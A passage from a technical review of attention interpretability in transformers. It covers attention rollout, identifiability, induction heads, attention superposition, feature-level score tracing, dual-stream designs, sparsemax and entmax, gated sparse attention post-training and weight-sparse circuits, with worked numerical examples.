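$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

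In the bottom row, "cabinet" gets a quarter of its information from "keys", although it does not attend to "keys" in either layer. Someone who looked only at the layer-2 table would think the model had based the verb on "near", which is neither singular nor plural.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder on this kind of task, and it chose the right form of the verb 96 percent of the time. They blanked out one word at a time to rank the words by how much the model depended on them, then compared this ranking with the attention each word received from the token that feeds the classifier. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. But ordinary weights from the first layer, where each position still holds its own word, reached 0.69. This supports the diagnosis that mixing makes later tables misleading, but it also means that rollout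 through six layers did hardly better than the first layer alone. For a small pretrained relative of BERT that classifies sentiment, neither method was much use. The last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for ordinary weights and 0.13 for rollout.

In this form, rollout averages all heads in a layer and ignores values and feed-forward networks, so an attention sink with a value close to zero counts as a major source of information. Rollout also assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that only about a fifth comes from other tokens in BERT. In models that generate text, masking gives early tokens more attention, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout would need a correction for this. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with raw attention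 and a related method of their own, and never on a benchmark that defines relevance independently of the model. Researchers still use rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to a transformer for regression, but treats the result as describing how rollout's own rule spreads information, which may differ from what happens to the model's vectors.

### How much of a word survives

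In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the mixing in BERT. They trained a linear map to turn a token's vector in a given layer back into its input vector, then picked the token in the same text whose input vector was closest to the result. Even in the last layer, this method found the right token 93 percent of the time.

They also estimated how much each input word contributes to a token's vector by measuring how strongly the vector responds to small changes in that word. After the first layer, a token's own word accounted for a median of 30.6 percent. The figure fell to 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12, still well above an equal share, about 1.7 percent in texts averaging 58 tokens. But for 30 percent of tokens in the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the token's own.

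The two results are compatible, because picking one word out of 58 takes little information. A vector can contain enough information to identify its word even when most of its content comes from other words. A researcher can say which word a position belongs to, but can't conclude that a head attending there uses that word. The percentages depend on the method. Kobayashi and colleagues' estimate covers single attention layers and lets contributions cancel out, while Brunner and colleagues include the feed-forward networks and add up sensitivities that can't cancel.

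Brunner and colleagues also proved that a BERT head's weights are not unique on long texts, as calculated earlier. For example, suppose each value is a single number, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that can't affect the output, and call the rest effective attention. Here, both sets of weights reduce to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. This removes the ambiguity, but the new numbers are proportional to the values, so they no longer show how the head divided its attention. The method is more informative with BERT's 64-number values. It removed the peak in attention to separators in the middle layers, as one would expect if heads attend to separators in order to do nothing.

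Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that the proof leaves out how a head generates its weights. A head computes its scores by multiplying queries by keys, and with 64 numbers per key it can't produce every possible table of scores. This makes the weights closer to unique than the proof suggests, though still not always unique. To reduce the remaining ambiguity, they proposed smaller keys or larger values, and found that such changes did not hurt performance on ten text classification datasets. The changes don't remove the mixing of words, however.

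### Many patterns for one task

Alternative weights for a single input may never occur in practice. But training itself can produce very different patterns for the same task, which is a more serious problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using Dyck languages, which are artificial languages of matched brackets. For example, "[()]" is a valid sequence, but "([)]" is not. A model reads the beginning of a sequence and predicts the next bracket. To close a bracket correctly, it has to use the type of the most recent bracket that is still open.

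A person would expect a head to attend to exactly that bracket. This is called a stack-like pattern because a simple program would keep the open brackets in a stack and check the top one. Earlier studies had found such heads and proved that they can solve the task.

Wen and colleagues asked what a two-layer transformer needs in order to predict perfectly at every length. They assumed that the first layer reports only each bracket's type and its depth, meaning how many brackets are open at that point. The second layer then has to satisfy a balance condition. For every opening bracket o and its matching closing bracket c,

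$$e^{s(o)}\,v(o)+e^{s(c)}\,v(c)=0$$

where s is the attention score that the current token gives to a bracket, and v is what the head's value path takes from it, with the mean subtracted. In other words, a matched pair must cancel out. To see why, imagine inserting the same matched pair into a sequence a thousand times. The correct next bracket stays the same. If the pair did not cancel, its contribution would swamp everything else after the rescaling step, and the model would lose track of which bracket is still open.

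Many attention patterns meet this condition. Take the sequence "[()", and suppose "[" has the value (1, 0), "(" has (0, 1) and ")" has (0, −1). With equal attention to all three, the round brackets cancel and only the direction of "[" is left, so the model can predict that the next closing bracket must be "]". The head could also give "(" twice as much weight as ")" if ")" had the value (0, −2). The first attention pattern is uniform and the second highlights a bracket that no longer matters, yet both models give the right answer. Wen and colleagues proved that uniform attention is enough to generate bracket sequences of any length, and models they trained with uniform attention reached over 99 percent accuracy.

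Ordinary training did not favour the stack-like pattern either. The researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most of their attention tables were not stack-like, and the tables changed with the random starting values and the learning rate. For one test sequence, the average squared difference between the tables of 40 such models was 2.20, or 2.27 without position information, compared with 2.85 for purely random tables. When the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24 for one way of encoding them. Other encodings and learning rates gave different patterns, but this result suggests that constraining the rest of a network can make a head's pattern more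 consistent.

The balance condition was more useful than the patterns for predicting which models would cope with longer inputs. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, ordinarily trained models did much worse, and those that violated the condition most tended to do worst. Wen and colleagues then put a few nested, fully matched pairs in front of a sequence during training and penalised any change in the model's predictions, since matched pairs should make no difference. The models became better balanced and more accurate on long sequences. The balance condition therefore helps explain how these models work, but it concerns weights and values together.

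A readable pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model only to copy its input. One layer attended to closing brackets, and another avoided one bracket type. Neither pattern has anything to do with copying, which the model can do by passing each token along in the residual stream.

The theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The exact balance condition holds for two-layer models with the simplified first layer and perfect predictions at every length. The proof that balance is sufficient also assumes a six-layer feed-forward network after attention. A second theorem covers models that are nearly perfect at a limited length, and shows that the permitted imbalance shrinks as the length grows. A third shows that two transformers with different functions can share any given weight matrix, so nobody can identify a model's function from one matrix alone.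 These theorems establish which solutions exist, but not how often a language model trained on ordinary text learns a misleading pattern. Wen and colleagues explicitly allow that researchers may be able to work out how a particular model functions by studying several components together.

### Induction heads: two patterns that make sense together

The best-known success of this kind is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without feed-forward networks. It continues a repeated sequence, so that after "photo shows photo" the model predicts "shows". Two heads do this together:

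- In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each word into the position after it. The position of "shows" now records that "photo" came before.
- In a later layer, the induction head at the second "photo" looks for a position that "photo" preceded. It finds "shows" and raises the probability of "shows" as the next word.

The later table alone would show "photo" attending to "shows" for no obvious reason, and the earlier one would show only attention to neighbours. Together they describe an algorithm that works for any pair of words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and whose output makes that token more likely. An attention table can't establish the second property,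 because it depends on the value path.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* examines 34 models during training to test whether induction heads explain in-context learning, measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, the drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, showed neither change. The models with induction heads also began to make the mistakes expected from predicting that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

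Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. For each head, they mixed every token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets α, and σ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. This lets a head search for a word by what came before it, without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. When the researchers removed induction heads from small models that had no feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for these models, medium for small models with feed-forward networks, and only correlational for large models.

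Later work supports the mechanism but complicates the claim that it explains most in-context learning. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance on artificial sequences when all induction heads were switched off, while switching off the same number of random heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from each of several small models. This clearly reduced copying in three of them but had weak effects in the GPT-2 family, possibly because other heads could do the same job. Removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did at least as much damage.

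The name "induction head" also covers more than one function. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly.

### Several jobs in one head, and one job in several heads

Induction heads are unusually easy to describe. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more than 90 percent of them. They suspect the cause is attention superposition, in which one head performs several unrelated functions and one function is spread over several heads. A table that looks meaningless might then be a mixture of readable patterns.

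To separate the functions, they train a replacement for each attention layer, which they call Lorsa. It has far more heads than the original, but each one is much simpler and only a few are active at a time. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in a layer, and at most 64 are active for any token. Training adjusts the units so that their combined output matches that of the original layer. The value of each unit is a single number, so its output at token i has a simple form:

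$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Each term is one token's contribution, its attention weight multiplied by its value. The sum multiplies a fixed direction in the residual stream.

One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and two heads of the original layer share its function almost equally. In Llama 3.1 8B, three units that respond to numbers pick up the first number in the prompt "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

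He et al. counted how many of the original heads in Pythia-160M it takes to account for 90 percent of each unit. About half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. The paper's main text gives the share spread over several heads as about 25 percent, which matches only the units that need at least three. Units that come mainly from one head can still share that head with other units. There are thousands of units and only 12 heads, so most heads must perform many functions, even though most of the units are inactive.

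Lorsa's decomposition has important limits. In one test, it left about 11 percent of the variation in the original layer's output unexplained. In Pythia-160M, groups of 64 units share their queries and keys, so they have the same attention pattern and differ only in their values. The researchers wanted simpler queries and keys, but performance fell sharply when they made these smaller than in the original heads. Lorsa can help separate functions within a layer, but the researchers failed to find units that work together across layers the way induction and previous-token heads do, so it has not yet explained how functions combine.

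### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, tried to explain the attention scores themselves. Their method at Anthropic starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few features. People then label the features by looking at the texts in which they are active. Because an attention score is a product of a query and a key, it splits into contributions from pairs of features:

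$$\text{score}=\sum_a\sum_b f_a\,g_b\,\bigl(u_a^{T}W_Q^{T}W_K\,u_b\bigr)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

f_a is the strength of feature a at the attending token, g_b is the strength of feature b at the token it may attend to, and each u is a feature's direction. Suppose a "name comes next" feature has strength 2 at the attending token, while a "first name" feature has strength 3 and an "aunt or uncle" feature has strength 1 at the other token. If the bracketed terms are 0.5 for the "first name" pair and 1 for the "aunt or uncle" pair, the pairs add 3 and 2 to the score. Researchers can then say that the head attends there mainly because the token is a first name, and partly because it refers to an aunt or uncle. They also calculate how much each head contributes to turning a feature at one position into a feature at another, by combining the head's attention weight with its value path.

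Kamath and colleagues applied this method to a passage that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends in "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Sally". An earlier version of the method could show only that the information came from the word "Sally". The new analysis found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", much as previous-token heads do. When the researchers weakened the "aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

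So a model can combine the simple induction rule with other information. A predicate such as "the previous word is the same as the current one" might describe this attention pattern perfectly and still miss part of the reason for it. The researchers also had to change between 3 and 10 percent of all heads. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the changes.

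In another case, the attention weights themselves seemed to contain the result of a check. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded differently to correct and incorrect sums.

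This is strong evidence about the examples studied, because the interventions tested the reasons for the patterns as well as the patterns themselves. But the method explains scores, and an attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing tokens. Researchers still have to search for the effects of those tokens by hand. Some of the computation also remains in unlabeled error terms. The explanation comes after training, from an additional network, so the method doesn't make the model readable by design.

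### Keeping words and context apart

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) limited the mixing by splitting the residual stream into two parts. The token stream starts with the word vectors, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only feed-forward networks add to it. Heads take their values from the token stream alone.

They also restrict how heads exchange information. In an ordinary transformer, the value and output matrices can combine numbers from any part of the stream. In the independent design, each head has its own section of the stream and can't read from the other sections. An intermediate design, Kronecker mixing, allows one adjustable number for each pair of heads. With six heads, a 6-by-6 table replaces a matrix of about 266,000 numbers, and a person can read from the table how strongly one head's section feeds into another's.

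The table shows their results for small two-stream models. The last column converts the change in loss into perplexity, the measure used for most language models so far.

| Attention mixing | Feed-forward mixing | Validation loss | Change in loss | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.42 | – | – |
| Kronecker | Unrestricted | 2.48 | +2.5% | +6% |
| Independent | Unrestricted | 2.50 | +3.3% | +8% |
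| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | +7.9% | +22% |

Kerce and Fox describe a performance penalty of 2.5 to 8 percent relative to a standard transformer, but the unrestricted model they compare against already has separate streams. In another experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3 percent. The full penalty for a readable design is therefore probably larger than 2.5 to 8 percent.

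The most interesting version for attention patterns freezes the token stream. Every position keeps its original word vector through all layers, and everything the model computes goes into the context stream. If a head in the last layer attends to "photo", the value it takes comes from the word "photo". For values, this solves the problem that rollout is meant to correct after training. The loss was 2.66, so freezing added no loss beyond that of the split itself.

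The restrictions also seem to make heads specialize more clearly. In a model with independent heads, one head attended most to the right earlier mention of a person or thing in 48.3 percent of cases, while the unrestricted model had several heads at 25 to 30 percent. Kerce and Fox also multiplied all attention scores by 16, which makes each head pick nearly a single token, and took the models' continued functioning as evidence that they had learned discrete algorithms. This test is less convincing because it doesn't distinguish the readable designs from the ordinary one. The loss rose by 16 percent with Kronecker mixing, 20 percent with unrestricted mixing and 27 percent with independent heads.

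All of these models have fewer than 30 million parameters and learned from children's school materials, which may be easier to process in a readable way than ordinary web text. The design also doesn't show why a head selects a particular token, because queries and keys still read the sum of both streams through unrestricted matrices. In a frozen-stream model, an earlier head could write "photo came before" into the context stream at "shows", and a later head could use that record to find the position. A reader would know that the later head took the word "shows", but would still need something like Kamath and colleagues' method to find out why it chose that position.

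## Training attention to be sparse enough to read

Tracing information through a transformer is hard partly because there are so many connections. When GPT-2, a small language model with 144 attention heads, processes a 64-token text, each head computes weights for 2,080 pairs of tokens. That makes about 300,000 weights in all, none exactly zero. Several groups have trained models to use only a few of these connections, so that a person could inspect every one. Because the remaining connections are learned, not chosen by people as they are with a mask, someone still has to work out what rule they follow.

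### Attention weights that can be exactly zero

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, because e raised to any finite score is positive. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that subtracts the same number τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$\text{sparsemax}_i(z)=\max(0,\ z_i-\tau)$$

The threshold τ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then τ = 1 gives weights of 1, 0 and 0.

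This is abrupt, since a lead of one point gives the top token all of the attention. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax, called entmax:

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}_i(z)=\max\bigl(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\bigr)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

At α = 2 this is sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 it becomes softmax. Any α above 1 can produce exact zeros. With α = 1.5, the function halves the example's scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, subtracts τ ≈ 0.089, and squares the positive results, which gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0.

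| Score | Softmax (α = 1) | Entmax with α = 1.5 | Sparsemax (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The weights still sum to one, so sparsemax and entmax leave in place the pressure that produces attention sinks.

### What translation heads did with sparse attention

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, used entmax in a transformer and learned a separate α between 1 and 2 for each head. Their translation models had six layers of eight heads, like the original transformer. BLEU was 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than with softmax on three language pairs and 0.9 points higher on English–German, but training ran at about 75 percent of softmax's speed.

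Most heads became less sparse at the start of training, but after about a thousand steps some became much sparser. The encoder heads of the English–German model ended up in two groups, one close to sparsemax and one between softmax and α = 1.5. The researchers suggest that spreading attention widely is useful while a model is still uncertain.

Some familiar patterns became slightly sharper. Previous-token heads gave the previous token a median weight of 93.5 percent with softmax and 95.9 percent with a learned α. The gain was clearer for heads that join the fragments of a word. Translation models often split rare words into several tokens, and one first-layer head attended to the current token unless that token was a fragment, when it attended to the neighbouring fragments as well. Correia and colleagues scored how strongly each head did this. Two heads in the adaptive model scored 88.5 and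 89.8 percent, while no softmax head scored above 80 percent.

Another head linked question words such as "what" to the question mark at the end of the sentence. It put 99.5 percent of its attention on the question mark, but its counterpart in the softmax model already put 98.5 percent there. Training also set this head's α to 1.05, which is almost softmax. One of the easiest heads to describe was among the least sparse, so a pattern can be readable without sparsity, though sparsity can sharpen it.

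### Whether sparser attention explains predictions better

Correia and colleagues studied what heads do in general and did not try to explain single predictions. Jain and Wallace had already found that attention weights in recurrent classifiers agree poorly with other measures of a word's importance to a prediction. Sparse weights could plausibly agree better, since they give zero weight to all but a few positions.

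Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* on three of the same datasets, using an LSTM and a small two-layer transformer. They compared the attention weights with two sets of gradients, one measuring how strongly the prediction responds to each input word and the other how strongly it responds to each state the attention layer averages. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the attention weights and each set of gradients.

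| Model and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | States, softmax | States, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

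Sparsemax mostly improved the agreement with states, but agreement with words fell in four of the six comparisons. The LSTM on SST is a real exception. Meister and colleagues also used a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity, and on IMDB the agreement with words declined as they increased the sparsity. When they deleted words instead of taking gradients, they found no consistent change.

The near-perfect agreement with states is less impressive because sparsemax produces some of it automatically. If a state's weight is exactly zero, a small change to that state usually leaves the weights and the output unchanged, so its gradient is also zero and the two rankings agree on it.

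They attribute the poor agreement with words to the familiar problem that attention selects states, and each state holds information about many words. They measured how evenly the input words influence a state, on a scale from 0 (a single word determines it) to 1 (all words matter equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. So even if a classifier used only three states, its evidence may come from more than three words.

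Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may make the encoder spread information more widely. Their measurements give little support for this, since the spread was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of six comparisons. More likely, the amount of mixing stays about the same and a sparse table makes it easier to overlook. They are right that nobody should assume, without evidence, that sparse attention is more interpretable. But they also mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did help explain decisions, so the question is still open.

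In the LSTM, though, attention was sparse only at the last step, after the encoder had freely mixed information from different words. Making attention sparse in every layer of a transformer should leave fewer routes for information to travel from one word's position to another's.

### A gate for every pair of tokens

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this to language models that have already been trained. Voita and colleagues had given each head a gate that training could close. Here every pair of tokens in every head has one. The gate from token i to token j is open (1) or closed (0) at random, with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

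$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\bigl(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\bigr)$$

The head then computes its usual softmax weights and multiplies each by its gate:

$$\text{SparseAttention}(Q,K,V)=\left[A\odot\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]V$$

In the small head from the first section, the first "photo" had dot products of 4, 0 and 4 with the keys of "photo shows photo". The gate to each "photo" is therefore open with probability 0.98, and the gate to "shows" with probability 0.5. If the gate to "shows" closes, its weight drops from 0.06 to 0, and the weight on each "photo" stays at 0.47.

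These weights no longer sum to one, so a head can close all its gates and pass on nothing about the text. The token "shows" still has a small effect although its gate is closed, because the softmax gave it 0.06 of the total, leaving 0.47 rather than 0.5 for each occurrence of "photo". The table of open gates lists the tokens whose values a head uses, but leaves out those that only affect the weights on other tokens.

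Because the gates reuse the existing queries and keys, the method adds no parameters and can start from a model's trained weights. The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is just the sum of the probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}|A|=\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

For the first "photo", that is 0.98 + 0.5 + 0.98, or about 2.46. Training can lower it by changing the queries and keys so that the dot product with "shows" becomes strongly negative. The random choice has no slope for training to follow, so training uses a smooth approximation of it.

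With nothing else to minimise, the model would close every gate. Draye and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on the language-modelling loss $\mathcal{L}$, close to the loss of the original model, and minimise the number of open gates over all layers ℓ subject to it:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_\ell\mathbb{E}|A_\ell|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{L}\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$$

In practice they solve

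$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_\theta\ \left[\sum_\ell\mathbb{E}|A_\ell|+\lambda\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}})\right]$$

by updating the model's parameters θ and the multiplier λ in turn. When the loss is above the target, λ grows and training concentrates on predicting text. When the loss is below it, λ shrinks and more gates close. With a fixed penalty, like the one Voita and colleagues used, a researcher has to retrain the model for each strength. The automatic multiplier also helps with instability. When the loss of one model jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure to close gates eased until the model had recovered. On a single GPU, the training took one week for GPT-2 and two for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

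### How few connections remain

Draye and colleagues set a target loss of 3.50 for GPT-2, which originally had a loss of 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, which originally had a loss of 2.25. They describe performance as preserved, which is nearly true, since perplexity at these targets is 2 percent higher for GPT-2 and 4 percent higher for OLMo-7B. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent.

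They don't say what these are percentages of. A 64-token text has 2,080 pairs in which a token attends to itself or an earlier token, and 0.22 percent of that is about five connections per head. If they counted all 64 × 64 pairs, the figure would be about nine. The table uses the first way of counting and includes a preliminary test with longer texts on Llama 3.2 1B.

| Model | Text length | Connections kept | Per head | Per token in each head |
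|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22% | about 5 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | about 580 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | about 134,000 | 16 |

The sparse GPT-2 uses about 660 connections across all its heads on a 64-token text, or about ten per token, which is few enough for a patient person to look at each one. A single head would have 64 connections if every token attended to exactly one other, so in a typical head most tokens now attend to nothing.

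That isn't true of the other two. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a constant percentage means more connections per token as the text gets longer. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads and would still use over half a million connections on a 512-token text. These models might become sparser with more training, but for now a person could read all their connections only on very short texts. Draye and colleagues reply that interpretability research normally uses short texts anyway. The longer test shows that sparsity need not harm retrieval. In long texts, the sparse Llama model found hidden facts with an accuracy of 0.919, against 0.918 for the ordinary model, and passkeys with an accuracy of 0.922, against 0.925.

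The remaining connections are also not simply the strongest ones in the original models. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers kept only each token's largest attention weights in the original models and set the rest to zero. Performance dropped sharply, even though this left more connections than the gates did. The sparse models must therefore have reorganised how they move information, not just ignored connections that never mattered.

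In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token, an uninformative pattern, stays high through the later layers. In the sparse version, it drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth onwards. One would expect this if a head can do nothing by closing its gates rather than by attending to the first token.

### Whether sparse means readable

Draye and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by circuit size, the number of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to the park and that Mary gave a ball to someone, and must continue with "John". In another, it must complete a year range with a later year. The researchers ranked heads by swapping their outputs between a correct prompt and an altered one, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of the model's preference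 for the right answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

The head counts are better evidence than the edge counts. Once training has closed more than 99 percent of the gates, a circuit can contain few edges, so much of the reduction in edges follows from the method. It is less obvious that circuits would also use fewer heads.

People may still not understand a smaller circuit. The best case in a language model is a copying task, where the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. The 9 heads show clean induction patterns, with each token attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance. A person can recognise this pattern at once but can't be sure from the table which rule produces it. If a text repeats the same sequence, "attend to the word that followed last time" and "attend to the word seven places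 back" can produce identical tables. Texts with repeats at varying distances would produce different tables for the two rules.

The addition example is even clearer. Draye and colleagues trained two four-layer models with one head per layer to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model's attention is scattered over all the digits. In the sparse model's first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the matching digits of the two numbers. In its second layer, the model attends to the carry only when there is one. This is how children learn to add, and a reader who knows the method can check the model against it. But the sparse toy model had a sparsity penalty throughout its training and a task with a textbook algorithm, and predicting ordinary text offers neither advantage.

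The most detailed example from ordinary language is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model completes with "small". In the sparse GPT-2, five heads carry 80 percent of the relevant effect, and all of them attend from the last position to "large". In the original model, the effect is spread across more than 40 heads. To explain why the five heads attend to "large", the researchers used a separately trained network that describes the feed-forward layers in terms of labelled features. The keys responded to features for size and opposition, and the queries mostly to features active inside quotation marks. The analysis took minutes, compared with hours for the ordinary model. Sparse attention made it easy to see where the heads attend, but explaining why they attend there, and how the value path converts "large" into "small", still required analysis added after training.

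Nobody seems to have sorted the connections that remain in GPT-2 or OLMo-7B by the rules they follow. Li and colleagues' global relevance could be adapted to do this by counting how many open gates fit rules such as "same word" or "previous token". With about 660 connections per text, a person could also read through the ones that fit no rule. Until someone does this, the claim that the patterns are more readable rests on a few examples and on there being fewer connections to read.

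The sparse model also reveals rather little about the model it came from. For two of the tasks, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The open connections of a sparse head overlapped with the strongest connections of the same head in the original by 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues say they did not intend to preserve the original circuits, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. The sparse version is still useful to someone willing to use it in place of the original, because it has nearly the same loss and far fewer connections to inspect.

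### Sparse weights instead of sparse attention

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Draye helped to write, lists attention-sparse training next to weight-sparse training, which limits the model's parameters instead of its attention. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes weight-sparse training done at OpenAI. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. On 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits they extracted were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss.

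Their circuit for closing a string shows why a head attends to a token and what it copies from it, which a sparse attention table alone does not show. An early feed-forward layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark, one for "this is a quote" and one for whether it is single or double. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit needs only 9 connections.

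Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested. Its first head attends about equally to every token, so its attention pattern isn't sparse and on its own reveals almost nothing about what the head does. But the head's value detects opening brackets, and the average of that value over the text indicates the depth. Gao and colleagues understood this well enough to predict that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

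Weight sparsity requires much more computation than sparse attention. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match frontier models. The researchers explained three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

Small circuits can also misrepresent a model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found problems with the pruning method that extracts them. In one model, a head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to a person's name to choose "he" or "she". In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to everything, and still worked because the remaining values responded only to names. The circuit was small, accurate and easy to read,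 but it had lost the attention pattern the model used. Pruning also produced a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task in which the correct next word is "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training itself is sound.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests, without extracting circuits, whether a single weight has a function that someone can state. The researchers gave a language model the texts where removing a weight changed the predictions most, and had it write a yes-or-no rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied restored at least 75 percent of the performance lost by removing it, and keeping it only where the rule did not apply restored no more than 25 percent. On text not given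 to the language model, 15 percent of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had rules that passed reliably. The share was 9.6 percent in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5 percent in an ordinary model of the same design.

They tested only feed-forward weights, but the method would suit sparse attention well. Someone could write a rule for a head's surviving connections, close every gate that breaks the rule and see whether the loss stays the same.

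## Replacing attention heads with readable programs

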